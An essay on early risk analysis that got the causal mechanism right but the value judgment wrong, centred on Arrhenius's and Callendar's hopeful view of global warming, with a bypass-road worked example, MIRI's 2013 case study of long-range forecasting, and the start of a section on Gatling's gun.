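# Getting the mechanism right but the value judgment wrong in early risk analysis

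## What does it mean to get the mechanism right and the value judgment wrong?

People who assess a technology early usually predict what it will cause and judge whether that will be good or bad. They can get the prediction right and the judgment wrong. For example, the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated in 1896 how far extra carbon dioxide would warm the planet. His physics has held up well, but he looked forward to the warming. The opposite also happens, when a critic correctly predicts what an invention will do and calls it a disaster, but most people later come to like it.

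When someone understands a machine but misjudges whether its result is good, the mistake is hard to catch, because they get the result they planned and that looks like confirmation that they were right. If they misunderstand the machine itself, they often find out soon, because it doesn't do what they expected.

Some terms help to keep the two claims apart. The *mechanism* is the causal process by which a technology produces its effects, such as carbon dioxide trapping heat. An *effect* is any difference the technology makes to something people might care about: a harvest, a commute, a death. A difference needs a comparison, and the *baseline* supplies it. The baseline is what would have happened without the technology (which is often not the same as what happened before it). The *weight* of an effect is how much each unit of it counts, for better or worse. The *verdict* is the overall judgment,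 and it is the sum, over all effects, of each effect's weight times its change from the baseline:

V = Σ wᵢ (xᵢ − bᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the level of some thing with the technology, bᵢ is its level without, and wᵢ is its weight. If V is positive, the technology is good on balance. The formula is crude because it converts every effect to one unit, and someone who thinks that no amount of saved time can make up for a death will reject that conversion. But it does show where mistakes can occur. Knowing the mechanism helps estimate the x's, though often only one or two of them, but it doesn't help set the weights and helps little with the baseline.

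### A bypass road

Suppose a town planner proposes a bypass. The mechanism is simple: drivers who are only passing through will take the faster road, so the queue on the main street will shrink. The planner draws up yearly figures and weights them in pounds.

| Effect, per year | Without the road | With the road | Weight per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours that drivers spend in the queue | 250,000 | 150,000 | −10 | +1,000,000 |
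| Serious injuries on the main street | 12 | 7 | −80,000 | +400,000 |
| Profits of the town's shops | 2,000,000 | 1,700,000 | +1 | −300,000 |
| Homes in town within earshot of the bypass | 0 | 200 | −2,000 | −400,000 |
| Cost of building and upkeep | 0 | 500,000 | −1 | −500,000 |
| Verdict | | | | +200,000 |

The road is a good idea because its benefits exceed its costs by £200,000 a year. We can now assume that the planner is right about the mechanism, so the through traffic does move to the bypass, and change one entry at a time.

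- The size of an effect: the bypass saves drivers 70,000 hours a year instead of 100,000. The verdict falls to −100,000. (Speed belongs here as well, since a benefit that arrives twenty years late is a smaller benefit.)
- The list of effects: nobody noticed that the embankment would dam a stream and flood fields, at £250,000 a year. The verdict is −50,000.
- The people counted: the planner stopped at the town boundary, and 150 homes in the next village can hear the lorries. At the same £2,000 a home, the verdict is −100,000.
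- The baseline: the council was going to lower the speed limit on the main street anyway, which would have cut serious injuries from 12 to 8. The bypass then prevents one injury a year and not five, and the verdict is −120,000.
- The weights: every figure in the two middle columns is correct, but quiet is worth £3,500 a home to the people who lost it. The verdict is −100,000.

A small change can flip this verdict because the gains and losses nearly cancel. Added together regardless of sign, they total £2.6 million, but the verdict depends on the much smaller difference between them. An analyst can be quite sloppy in accounting for a technology with huge benefits and trivial costs and still reach the right verdict, but not for one with large effects on both sides, however well they understand how it works.

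### Impact errors and weighting errors

The five failures fall into two groups that need different remedies. An *impact error* is a wrong verdict caused by factual mistakes about the size, speed, range or victims of the effects. The overestimated time savings, the missing flood and the wrong baseline are impact errors, and better surveys would have caught them. A *weighting error* is a wrong verdict from someone who foresaw the effects but gave them the wrong weight, so a traffic survey would not help.

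Leaving out the village was an impact error if the planner didn't know that sound carries that far. It was a weighting error, with a weight of zero, if the planner knew but thought the villagers were no concern of the town's. The table looks the same in both cases, so the test is what the planner would have done on learning the full effects. If the planner would have withdrawn the verdict, it was wrong by the planner's own values; otherwise, the planner and the villagers disagree about whether the villagers' interests should count.

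A sceptic will object that most supposed value errors are factual errors further down the causal chain. Noise matters only because of its effects, such as spoiled sleep. The weight on noise is therefore a sum, over everything people ultimately care about, of how much a unit of noise changes that thing times how much the thing matters. Suppose the planner reached the £2,000 weight by assuming that a home near the bypass would suffer 100 bad nights a year, and by pricing each at £20. If the true number is 175, the weight should have been £3,500, and the apparent failure to value quiet was a factual error about sleep. Arrhenius fits the objection rather well. In a 1908 passage that the history-of-science magazine Distillations reprints, he expected a warmer earth to bring forth "much more abundant crops", which is a forecast about farming first and a value judgment only after that.

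The objection is right about many cases, probably most of the famous ones. But the £3,500 also depends on valuing each of 100 bad nights at £35. Two people can agree on which bad nights will occur and still disagree about how a bad night compares with two hours in a queue, whether a villager's night counts as much as a townsman's, or whether a night fifty years from now counts as much as one tonight. Following the causal chain further doesn't settle these disagreements, because they are about how much the final effects matter.

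Even when the error is wholly factual, the facts that show the verdict is wrong are usually of a different kind from the facts that establish the mechanism. Someone who is good at predicting traffic isn't thereby qualified to study sleep. So a good record on the mechanism supports the verdict less than it seems to, whether the error is one of fact or of value.

### The 2013 MIRI project

The question came up in a June 2013 email about AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, wanted to answer the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson had asked how anyone should act on the conclusion that AIs might be unfriendly to humans, given how little anyone knew about AI. His doubt turned out to rest on his belief that AI was centuries away, so Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013), in *Can we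 know what to do about AI?*, took up a harder version of the question. They asked how anyone could know so far ahead what to do about AI, even if it might well arrive in the second half of the century.

Muehlhauser hypothesized that it is very hard to nudge a specific distant event in a good direction with a targeted action today. Such an action might have no lasting effect, miss its target, or backfire. It can backfire when the analysis behind it gets the mechanism right but the value judgment wrong, because the action then has its intended effect, but that effect makes things worse.

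Jonah Sinick, who had done a similar inquiry into mosquito nets for the charity evaluator GiveWell, studied past attempts to plan decades ahead and reported by email. MIRI committed in advance to publishing the whole exchange with minor editing, which is why the wrong turns are on record. Three of the cases came from a paragraph that Muehlhauser and a co-author had cut from an earlier paper because they had no time to check it. Sinick sent his assessments of all three within about an hour and a half on a Saturday in June.

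Arrhenius was one of the three. Sinick found that Arrhenius got the chemistry right but forecast emissions far too low and was wrong to expect a benefit. He added that people who had burned more fuel on Arrhenius's advice would have done more harm than good. Another was the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, whose 1975 report on reactor safety predicted one core-damage accident in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The Three Mile Island accident happened after about 500 years of operation, in a type of reactor that the report had not covered. Sinick set the case aside because it was too specialised and involved many small predictions but no salient ones.

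The last was the physicist Leo Szilard, who patented the nuclear chain reaction and, so the story went, kept the patent from the Nazis. Sinick thought the danger was too obvious for the forecast to be impressive. The story was also doubtful. In the study that MIRI's *New report* (2015) on Szilard summarises, Katja Grace went back to the sources and could not establish whether he meant the patent to hide the technology or to alert the military, though the patent did neither.

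Muehlhauser then suggested more cases, but Sinick found most of them unhelpful. He could not connect Cold War education policy to the outcome of the Cold War. He could not confirm a story that a think tank funded by the Ford Foundation had rescued India's economy in 1991. Most of the scientists who had hidden their discoveries for fear of military use seemed irrelevant to him, because in modern science somebody else soon finds the same thing. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who feared that automation would make low-skilled workers unemployable, struck him as naive, at least in hindsight.

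China's one-child policy was a more instructive case because its effect was hard to separate from the baseline trend. Sinick noted that fertility fell from 5.9 children per woman in 1970 to 2.63 in 1980 and then to 1.63, and that it might have fallen nearly as far without the policy. He couldn't determine how large the policy's effect was or whether it was good. He guessed that the policy was bad on net, "based on very superficial considerations".

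Sinick's most careful work went into the Club of Rome's *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 book in which four researchers used a computer model of the world to project population, industry, food, pollution and resources a century ahead. Before reading it, he thought the book had overlooked how one resource can substitute for another. He noted that none of the four was much over thirty, judged the project doomed from the start and declared the investigation complete. Muehlhauser asked whether the analysis had in fact been wrong. Two weeks later, Sinick had read most of the book and reversed himself. *The Limits to Growth* discusses substitution at length. It argues that even with unlimited resources, exponential growth in their use would produce exponential growth in pollution, and that each further cut in pollution costs more than the one before. MIRI reported his conclusion that both critics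 and defenders had misrepresented the book, and that it makes no significant predictions that turned out wrong.

The book mostly supports Sinick's summary that it makes very few strong claims, if any. Its main conclusion is conditional on present growth trends continuing unchanged. In that case, the world will reach the limits within a hundred years of 1972 (by 2072, not the 2100 in Sinick's paraphrase), and the most probable result is a "rather sudden and uncontrollable decline" in population and industrial capacity. The book calls its model "imperfect, oversimplified, and unfinished". But it also says that further revisions are not expected to alter its broad conclusions substantially, which is a bolder claim than Sinick's summary suggests.

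A conditional forecast about 2072 would also have been hard to prove wrong by 2013, and later checks have not settled whether it is right. Gaya Herrington compared four of the model's scenarios with data available in 2019 and reported in the Club of Rome's *Data check on the world model that forecast global collapse* (2021) that all four fitted fairly well. Pollution brings on a collapse in one of the two best-fitting scenarios, while extraordinary technical progress limits the damage to a moderate decline in the other. Because those two diverge significantly only after 2020, their good fit doesn't show which is coming. In *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023), Nebel, Kling and colleagues tuned the model to fifty years of data and got a collapse between 2024 and 2030, but they warned against relying on the timing.

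It can also be hard to separate the mechanism from the value judgment. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that the design of the scenarios already ranks ways of life, because every path that assumes growth, capitalist or socialist, ends in collapse. This argument has some merit, since whoever builds a model decides what goes into it, as the planner did in giving the bypass table five rows, and those decisions depend partly on a view of what matters. But a reader who can see the rows can still add one that the planner left out.

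MIRI published this work after only a few cases, partly to get feedback, and warned that it could not yet "draw any confident conclusions" about its core questions. The warning should be taken literally, because Sinick described much of the work on Arrhenius as surface impressions, and MIRI listed cases such as the Green Revolution and Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* but never investigated them.

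### Which cases count

For forty years, people argued about a prediction that *The Limits to Growth* does not contain. A usable case therefore first needs a documented early prediction, in the analyst's own words, that is definite enough to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that past long-range forecasts taught him little, often because forecasters had stated them too vaguely. One can check a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but a 1964 forecast of "reliable" weather forecasts is harder to check, and claims that an invention will benefit mankind tend to be harder still.

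Events must also have borne out the mechanism, at least in part, or the case is an ordinary failed prediction. That excludes the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists agreed on precautions for experiments with recombinant DNA. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015) on the conference, which summarises another study by Grace, the specific dangers that had alarmed them turned out to be effectively nonexistent. (Grace also found that the conference plausibly averted regulation, and left open whether that was good for society, which is a rare instance of an author reporting an effect and declining to add a verdict.)

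Finally, people must since have disputed the verdict. Szilard's case doesn't meet this condition, since hardly anyone now thinks he was wrong to fear the bomb. The condition requires only dispute because a later generation may reject an early verdict if it has learned more or if it wants different things, and only the first clearly means the early analyst was mistaken. Arrhenius's case meets all three conditions.

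## Why did the first scientists to predict global warming expect it to do good?

Arrhenius set out to explain the ice ages, not to predict global warming. Geologists in the 1890s knew that ice had once covered Sweden and much of the rest of northern Europe, but they could not satisfactorily explain why it had come or gone. The Stockholm Physics Society, which Arrhenius had founded, argued about the question at its fortnightly meetings. One of its members, the geologist Arvid Högbom, had concluded that the amount of carbon dioxide in the air might once have been several times greater than now, or considerably less. Arrhenius wondered how far it would have to fall to cause an ice age.

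The same calculation gives the warming that would follow an increase in carbon dioxide, which is the result people remember. But Arrhenius had spent a year thinking about ice ages before he considered warming, and he continued to judge warming by comparing it with them.

### The 1896 calculation

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation, or invisible heat, that the ground sends back up. Arrhenius first needed to know how strongly it absorbs this heat in the real atmosphere, where water vapour absorbs it too, and no laboratory of the time could measure that. Crawford (1997), in *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context*, explains that Arrhenius used the American astronomer Samuel Langley's measurements of infrared radiation from the full moon. The moon's rays cross more air, and so more carbon dioxide and water vapour, when the moon is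 low than when it is overhead. The amount of water vapour in the air also varies from night to night. Arrhenius compared the strength of the rays at different moon heights and on different nights to estimate how much each gas absorbed.

Next, Arrhenius calculated the energy balance of the air and the ground. A body gives off heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, and in the long run the air and the ground must each lose as much heat as they gain. If the air absorbs more of the heat rising from the ground, it sends more back down, and the ground warms until it again loses as much heat as it gains. To simplify the calculation, he treated the whole atmosphere as one layer with one temperature and assumed that winds, ocean currents and clouds would stay the same.

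Arrhenius then corrected his calculation for water vapour, a correction still used in climate models. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so warming from carbon dioxide leads to further warming. He assumed that relative humidity would stay the same, worked out the extra vapour and recalculated the temperature.

He did all this by hand for every ten degrees of latitude from 70° north to 60° south, in four seasons, at five levels of carbon dioxide. Crawford cites estimates of 10,000 to 100,000 calculations. At the end of 1895 he told a friend he could hardly believe that "so trifling a matter has cost me a full year".

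The table below compares the yearly averages from the resulting paper, *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air* (1896), with the warming implied by the current estimate of 2.5 to 4 °C for each doubling of carbon dioxide.

| Carbon dioxide, relative to the 1890s | Arrhenius's change across latitudes (°C) | Change at 2.5 to 4 °C per doubling (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | −3.0 to −3.4 | −1.4 to −2.3 |
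| 1.5 | +3.2 to +3.7 | +1.5 to +2.3 |
| 2 | +5.0 to +6.1 | +2.5 to +4.0 |
| 2.5 | +6.4 to +8.0 | +3.3 to +5.3 |
| 3 | +7.3 to +9.3 | +4.0 to +6.3 |

Arrhenius noticed a pattern in his own figures. Raising carbon dioxide by half warmed the earth by about 3.4 °C, and to get another 3.4 °C he had to raise it by half again, to between 2 and 2.5 times its starting level. Equal multiplications of the gas give equal additions of temperature, which makes the warming proportional to the logarithm of the concentration:

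ΔT = 3.4 × ln(C/C₀) / ln 1.5

Here C₀ is the starting concentration and C the new one. The rule gives about 5.8 °C of warming for a doubling. It holds roughly because the gas already absorbs most of the heat at some wavelengths, so each additional ton absorbs less. Arrhenius claimed it only for the range he had investigated, but scientists still use a rule of this form with a smaller multiplier.

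Arrhenius also calculated that carbon dioxide would have to fall to between 55 and 62 percent of its level at the time to cause an ice age. That is 165 to 186 parts per million, starting from the 300 that Högbom assumed. The true figure for the ice ages, which nobody could measure until much later, is 180 to 200.

Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *By the Light of the Silvery Moon*, judge that Arrhenius was "more lucky than right" in his figure for the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Langley's measurements did not reach the wavelengths near 15 microns, where carbon dioxide does most of its warming, and the absorption that Arrhenius inferred from them made his answer too high. His single-layer atmosphere made it too low, because it left out the high, cold, dry air where carbon dioxide matters most. If he had corrected only the absorption data, he would have predicted only modest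 warming, and if he had used his faulty data in a modern many-layered model, he would have predicted far more than anyone now expects. The two mistakes partly cancelled, but his figure is still more than 50% above the middle of the current range.

Arrhenius's method was sounder than his estimate of the warming. Archer and Pierrehumbert note that nothing in the century since has undermined the way he set up the problem, including the energy balance and the feedback from water vapour.

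### Three thousand years

Arrhenius expected the warming to come very slowly. Högbom had calculated that burning a year's coal, about 500 million tons, raised the amount of carbon dioxide in the air by roughly a thousandth. Arrhenius estimated that the sea would absorb five-sixths of any addition.

Later accounts draw different conclusions from these two numbers. In *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2011), part of his online history *The Discovery of Global Warming*, the historian Spencer Weart says carbon dioxide would take about 3,000 years to double. Crawford gives 500 years, or 3,000 if there were no sea, while Archer and Pierrehumbert give 1,000. *A Tribute to the Memory of Svante Arrhenius* (2008), by three of his grandchildren, Arrhenius, Caldwell and Wold, doesn't mention doubling but says he expected 3 to 4 °C of warming in about 3,000 years.

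The arithmetic supports the grandchildren. If coal adds a thousandth a year and a sixth of that stays in the air, the concentration rises by one part in 6,000 each year. After 3,000 years it has risen by half, and by Arrhenius's rule a rise of a half brings 3.4 °C. A doubling would take 6,000 years. Without the sea, the same rise of a half would take 500 years and a doubling 1,000, which is the figure in Archer and Pierrehumbert. (Crawford seems to have attached the 500 and the 3,000 the wrong way round, since the sea slows the rise.)

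The concentration actually reached about 425 parts per million in 2025, 129 years after 1896. At the pace of 1896, that rise would have taken around 2,500 years. The next table shows the warming that the logarithmic rule gives for the expected and actual concentrations, starting from 300 parts per million, first with Arrhenius's multiplier and then with 3 °C per doubling.

| | Carbon dioxide (parts per million) | Warming by Arrhenius's figure (°C) | Warming at 3 °C per doubling (°C) |
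|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, had coal burning stayed at the 1896 rate | 306 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 2025, actual | 425 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 years after 1896, at the 1896 rate | 450 | 3.4 | 1.8 |

The world has warmed by about 1.4 °C since the late nineteenth century. This is close to 1.5 °C partly by coincidence, because the oceans delay the warming, other greenhouse gases add to it, and haze from burning fuel offsets some of it. Arrhenius's calculations implied that carbon dioxide would reach 450 parts per million around the year 4900, but at the recent growth of two to three parts per million a year, it will reach that level in the 2030s.

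He made two mistakes about the pace of warming. He assumed that coal burning would stay at the level of his own day, although industry was growing fast. He also assumed that the sea would absorb its share of the carbon dioxide at once, but the warm surface layer mixes slowly with the deep water, so most of the uptake takes a very long time.

### What they hoped for

Arrhenius first said that he welcomed the warming in a popular lecture in Stockholm in February 1896. It would let our descendants, if only distant ones, "live under a warmer sky and in a less harsh environment", in Crawford's translation. The more famous line, about "more equable and better climates", comes from Arrhenius (1908), in *Worlds in the Making*, the English version of a Swedish bestseller. Some accounts run the two together. In Physics Today's *Climate change impacts* (2015), for example, Weart introduces the line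 as something Arrhenius claimed in 1896, although his own footnote gives the 1908 book. (Arrhenius attracts this sort of thing. *We are evaporating our coal mines into the air* (2006) traces the sentence in its title, often credited to him, to four other people.)

By 1908 Arrhenius had changed his mind about the pace of warming. Coal burning had grown a good deal in twelve years, and he suggested in the book that the warming might appear within a few centuries. The 3,000-year timescale often used to excuse him applies to the lecture but not to the book, and his hope was the same in both. According to his grandchildren, he even regretted that only remote descendants would enjoy the benefits.

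Arrhenius had reasons for his hope, and some came from his calculation. He predicted a more "equable" climate because his table showed the high latitudes warming more than the tropics, and he expected the difference between day and night to shrink as well. The far north has since warmed the most. He also had an example of a warmer earth in the Tertiary period, before the ice ages, when plants and animals of mild climates lived in the Arctic. The 1896 paper calls it a "genial time" and then lists the countries that the ice later buried, from Ireland to Russia, a contrast that makes the warmer climate look better.

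Carbon dioxide also feeds plants, so he expected larger harvests, which Distillations quotes him as promising to "rapidly propagating mankind". Like many educated people of his time, he held what Crawford calls "optimistic evolutionism", the belief that human progress tends to improve the world. This made him more likely to see a by-product of industry as beneficial than as hazardous.

Arrhenius's colleagues went further. In 1901 the Swedish meteorologist Nils Ekholm proposed that people might one day regulate the climate on purpose, releasing carbon dioxide from deep in the ground to prevent another ice age. The German chemist Walther Nernst, who had worked alongside Arrhenius in the 1880s, is supposed to have imagined setting fire to coal seams not worth mining, to warm the earth and fertilize crops. The evidence for this is thin. The Discovery of Global Warming takes the story from an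 interview the physicist James Franck gave to the historian Thomas Kuhn decades later, and describes the idea as a fantasy, not a plan. Still, the idea is the logical next step if warming is good, and its effects would have been very hard to undo.

Not everyone at the time expected warming to do good. In October 1902, the Selma Morning Times in Alabama told its readers that a Swedish professor had "a new theory of the extinction of the human race" by burning coal, according to the Zinn Education Project's *Oct. 15, 1902*. The newspaper relied on the same mechanism as Arrhenius and had no better information about its effects, so its prediction of extinction was a wild guess in the opposite direction.

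### Callendar's measurements

For about thirty years, most scientists thought Arrhenius was wrong about the physics. Guy Stewart Callendar, an English steam engineer who studied the weather in his spare time, revived the idea. His 1938 paper is a better test of the optimistic view of warming than anything Arrhenius wrote, because Callendar believed the warming had already begun.

*CO2, the greenhouse effect and global warming* (Anderson, Hawkins and Jones, 2016) describes how Guy Callendar estimated the warming caused by carbon dioxide. He collected temperature records from 147 stations around the world and found that the land had warmed by about 0.3 °C since 1880. He selected old measurements of carbon dioxide that seemed to come from clean air and found a rise of 6 per cent between 1880 and 1935. Both figures agree well with modern reconstructions. He then calculated the effect of the gas,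 using better absorption data than Langley's and a model atmosphere with several layers, and attributed about half the warming to it.

His forecast was poor. He expected a further 0.16 °C by the end of the twentieth century, and the actual warming over the century was about 0.6 °C. Anderson and colleagues show that his equations were not to blame. They fitted a curve to his published graph, in which temperature rises by 2.28 times the natural logarithm of carbon dioxide, and fed it the real history of greenhouse gases and haze. It gave 0.52 °C. What Callendar got wrong was the future of industry. As Archer and Pierrehumbert point out in a companion commentary, *The Sky is Rising!* (2011), he assumed that emissions would stay constant, just as Arrhenius had. (He was lucky too. Climate scientists now attribute most of the warming before 1940 to natural causes, so he was right that burning fuel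 warms the earth but wrong to think that he had caught it happening.)

Callendar claimed three benefits. A little more warmth would help farmers at the northern edge of cultivation, more carbon dioxide would make well-placed plants grow faster, and the "deadly" glaciers would stay away indefinitely. He was right about the direction of all three effects. For the 0.16 °C of warming he forecast, they may even have been a fair list of what mattered, since that little warming would flood few coasts and a northern farmer might well notice it. Much of his optimism came from his low forecast of emissions.

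The mood lasted into the 1950s, when the cartoonist Virgil Partch illustrated a book that promised a "boom in the north".

### How the verdict turned

Roger Revelle, an American oceanographer, was the first prominent scientist to say publicly that the warming might do serious harm. In 1956 he told *Time* magazine that it might have "a violent effect on the earth's climate". He thought the ice of Greenland and Antarctica might eventually melt and flood the coasts, and in 1957 he told a congressional committee that southern California and Texas might become real deserts.

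With the chemist Hans Suess, Revelle had shown that the chemistry of seawater limits how quickly the sea can take up carbon dioxide, so the gas could build up in the air. But he had learned almost nothing new about what warming would do to people. Weart remarks in Physics Today that everyone understood the talk of deserts as speculation, "more science fiction than scientific prediction". Revelle's advantage over Arrhenius was that he had thought of more things that could go wrong. Others soon gave warnings too. The U.S. Naval Institute (1958) published an article warning that human productivity might be bringing about a natural disaster "unprecedented in civilized times".

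The chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide in the late 1950s on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from factories and forests, and by the early 1960s the level was plainly rising fast. Weart (1997) calls the shift largely a matter of luck, because the research behind it had other aims. Some of the key data on infrared absorption, for instance, came from work for the American military.

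In 1963 the Conservation Foundation, a private American body, brought together experts on carbon dioxide, climate, fisheries and farming. They concluded that continued burning of fossil fuels would change the earth, "more than likely for the worse". Arrhenius had expected a change for the better. Yet the experts admitted that they could hardly say what the dangers were. They suspected that forests would grow better, and thought that shifts in fish stocks could be good or bad. The only harm they felt sure of was that melting glaciers would raise the sea and flood low-lying land. The main difference from the earlier work in Stockholm was that this group included people who knew about fish and crops.

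Two years later, the American president's science advisers reported that the change in climate might be measurable by 2000 and "could be deleterious" to human beings. In 1966, however, a panel of the National Academy of Sciences warned against dire predictions. It pointed out that natural changes of similar size had had "locally catastrophic effects" but had not stopped the progress of civilization. The panel measured harm by whether civilization survives rather than by how many people lose their homes.

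By 1970 the environmental movement had also taught the public to see factory smoke and pesticides as signs of damage, where an earlier generation had seen progress. This probably made scientists readier to look for harm, but I don't think it fully explains why their verdict on warming changed.

that suspicion survives a reading of the later reports, whose lists of harms consist of things nearly everybody already counted as harms, such as drowned towns, failed harvests and deaths in heat waves.

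By the time of the Academy's 1977 report, computer models and simpler calculations both gave roughly 3 °C of warming for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The Academy's panel had at first suspected that waste heat and dust from cities and power stations might disturb the climate. According to the National Academies' *Overview and Recommendations*, it found instead that carbon dioxide had the greatest apparent potential to do so over the next few centuries. The panel still counted an Arctic Ocean open to shipping as a benefit. Among the harms, it listed disrupted fisheries, droughts and a possible surge of polar ice that could raise the sea by about 5 metres within 300 years. But it was reasoning from general principles and said it could not specify the consequences for farming.

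Another Academy report, in 1983, began to quantify the effects of warming. Its experts studied how soybean yields varied with temperature, simulated the growth of wheat, calculated how much seawater expands as it warms, and used coral reefs to find how high the sea stood in earlier warm periods. They noted that hotter summers would bring more deaths. They also conceded that they might be "overlooking things that should alarm us". Nobody foresaw, for example, that bark beetles, no longer killed off by hard winters, would devastate the forests of the American West.

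During the 1980s researchers also began to ask how people and ecosystems would adapt, which led them to consider the speed of warming. A farmer can switch crops within a year, but a forest can only move towards the pole as fast as its trees can spread. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency concluded that some forests might be unable to keep up with the warming.

The last serious dissent among the experts came in 1990, over the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. Russian climatologists argued that warming would have important benefits, which was a reasonable claim for Siberia. The panel could not agree on whether the world's farmland would become more or less productive. It settled the dispute by acknowledging deep uncertainty about the overall effect while warning of severe effects in some regions,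 including a sea level rise of up to a metre by 2100 that would displace tens of millions of people.

A closer look at individual regions resolved the matter. For a 1997 report, the IPCC compared more than a dozen climate models and considered each region's wealth and politics along with its weather. It found that Africa was the most vulnerable continent, largely because "widespread poverty limits adaptation capabilities", while the well-run farms of Europe and North America might even gain from modest warming. By 2001, in Weart's judgment, scientists understood all the major impacts at the global scale, and later reports mainly added regional detail and confidence.

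### The hopes against the evidence

The world has now warmed by 1.4 °C, so the early hopes, mainly for farming, can be checked against what has happened. Extra carbon dioxide makes many crops grow faster, and the growing season has lengthened in the north, so Arrhenius and Callendar were right about both effects. But heat and drought counteract these benefits, most of all in countries that are already hot. The overall effect on agriculture was still unclear in 1990, and Weart writes that it was recognized as harmful around 2000.

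The hope of a "less harsh environment" was also partly right. Cold still kills more people than heat does in most countries, so warming saves lives by making winters milder. But the lives saved are mostly in places with cold winters, many of them rich, while heat deaths are concentrated in hot places where few people can afford cooling. The balance also worsens as warming continues, because fewer cold days are left to eliminate and dangerously hot days become more common.

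Callendar's third benefit, the postponed ice age, is probably real and would be enormous if an ice age were due, but none is. Even without human emissions, the slow changes in the earth's orbit would be unlikely to bring the ice back for many thousands of years. Most of the protection from today's emissions therefore covers a period that didn't need it. People facing an approaching ice age could burn some coal then, if any remained.

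The harms of warming include rising seas, heat waves, droughts, floods and damaged ecosystems. Economists disagree much less about whether a few degrees of warming would cause a net loss than about how large it would be. Their estimates range from a few per cent of world income to well over ten per cent, and much depends on how they value deaths, species and the distant future.

Much of that loss comes from the change itself and would occur even if the new climate were no worse than the old one. People have built ports for the present sea level and planted crops that suit the present rainfall. Archer and Pierrehumbert observe that Sweden spent a century building hydroelectric dams for the climate of the past. The Tertiary climate was genial for the creatures that had evolved in it. Arrhenius compared two climates as if one could choose between them, and left out the harm caused by moving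 from one to the other.

### Would Arrhenius have withdrawn it?

The mistakes in his verdict were mostly about impact. He had the pace wrong by a factor of about twenty. He left out sea level rise, droughts and heat waves. He thought mainly of the colder regions, although most people live elsewhere. He also compared a warmer world with a frozen one, when the real alternative was the mild climate he already had.

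Of these, the mistaken pace mattered most. Spread over 3,000 years, 3.4 °C is about a tenth of a degree per century, and the earth is now warming around twenty times as fast. At the slower pace, farmers could change crops over many generations, most forests could move, and towns could rebuild inland as their old buildings wore out. The sea would still eventually rise a long way. It is an open question whether such slow warming would be good or bad on balance, so his 1896 verdict on the warming he expected may not have been wrong.

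By 1908 Arrhenius had cut his estimate of how long the warming would take from millennia to centuries, but he was as hopeful as before because he did not know that the harm depends on the speed of warming. He would also have needed the committees' list of effects to change his mind.

He probably would have withdrawn his verdict if he had seen that list. The reasons he gave were larger harvests and an easier life for mankind, and on the evidence since about 2000, warming works against both for most people. He also took evidence about deaths seriously. When smallpox reached Stockholm in 1913, he wrote a book full of statistics to persuade the public to accept vaccination. He wasn't attached to coal, either. His grandchildren report that he campaigned against wasting fossil fuels and argued for water, wind and solar power, although he was worried about fuel running out, not about the climate.

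The best reason to doubt that more knowledge would have changed Arrhenius's view is that the Russian climatologists of 1990 knew far more than he did and still saw much to welcome in warming, because they were thinking of Siberia. As a Swede, Arrhenius could also have welcomed it if he gave enough weight to the north. That would have been a weighting error, or at least a disagreement about weights, and no further fact about Africa would have changed his mind. But his 1908 book promised better harvests to mankind, not just to the north, and he would have had to withdraw that promise if he had known about the harm elsewhere.

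## How did people's responses to machine guns and labour-saving machines upset early verdicts?

Arrhenius assumed that people would keep burning coal at the 1890s rate, which weakened his verdict. Carbon dioxide traps heat whatever people think of it, but a gun or a loom has hardly any effect until people decide what to do with it. Anyone who judges such a machine early therefore has to guess how governments, employers and customers will respond. Several inventors and critics understood the machines well but misjudged these responses. Some expected deadlier weapons to bring peace, and others expected labour-saving machines to bring ruin.

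When machines make fighting easier or cloth cheaper, people often want more of it. Many early verdicts rested on the assumption that the amount was fixed, so a better gun would mean fewer soldiers and a better loom would mean fewer weavers.

### Gatling's arithmetic

The American inventor Richard Gatling patented a hand-cranked gun with six revolving barrels in November 1862, during the Civil War. He explained his motive in an 1877 letter quoted in American Heritage's *Doctor Gatling And His Gun*. In 1861 he had watched troops leave Indianapolis for the front and come back wounded, sick or dead. Most of the dead had died of sickness and exposure. He reasoned that if a gun let one man do "as much battle duty as a hundred", countries would not need large armies, and fewer soldiers would face battle and disease.

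Gatling was right that disease was a major danger to soldiers. It killed about two Union soldiers for every one that the enemy killed. His claim that the gun would let one man do the fighting of a hundred was not wildly exaggerated either. His early guns fired around 200 rounds a minute, while a soldier with a muzzle-loading rifle managed two or three. However, each gun needed a crew of several men.

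To test the rest of his claim, suppose that two armies of 100,000 soldiers fight with ordinary rifles, and that each loses a tenth of its men to disease and a twentieth to the enemy. (The Union army's losses were close to this.) Each side then has 15,000 deaths. Deaths from disease rise with the number of soldiers. Deaths in battle rise with the enemy's firepower and also with the number of men there are to hit. If both armies have N soldiers, and each soldier has g times the old firepower, then

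deaths per side = 0.1 N + 5,000 × g × (N / 100,000)²

The army's size is squared because smaller armies fire less and also offer fewer targets. Gatling's claim sets g at 100.

| | Soldiers per side | Deaths from disease | Deaths in battle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rifles | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| New guns, armies cut a hundredfold | 1,000 | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| New guns, armies cut to about a sixth | 16,000 | 1,600 | 12,800 | 14,400 |
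| New guns, armies at full size | 100,000 | 10,000 | everyone else | 100,000 |

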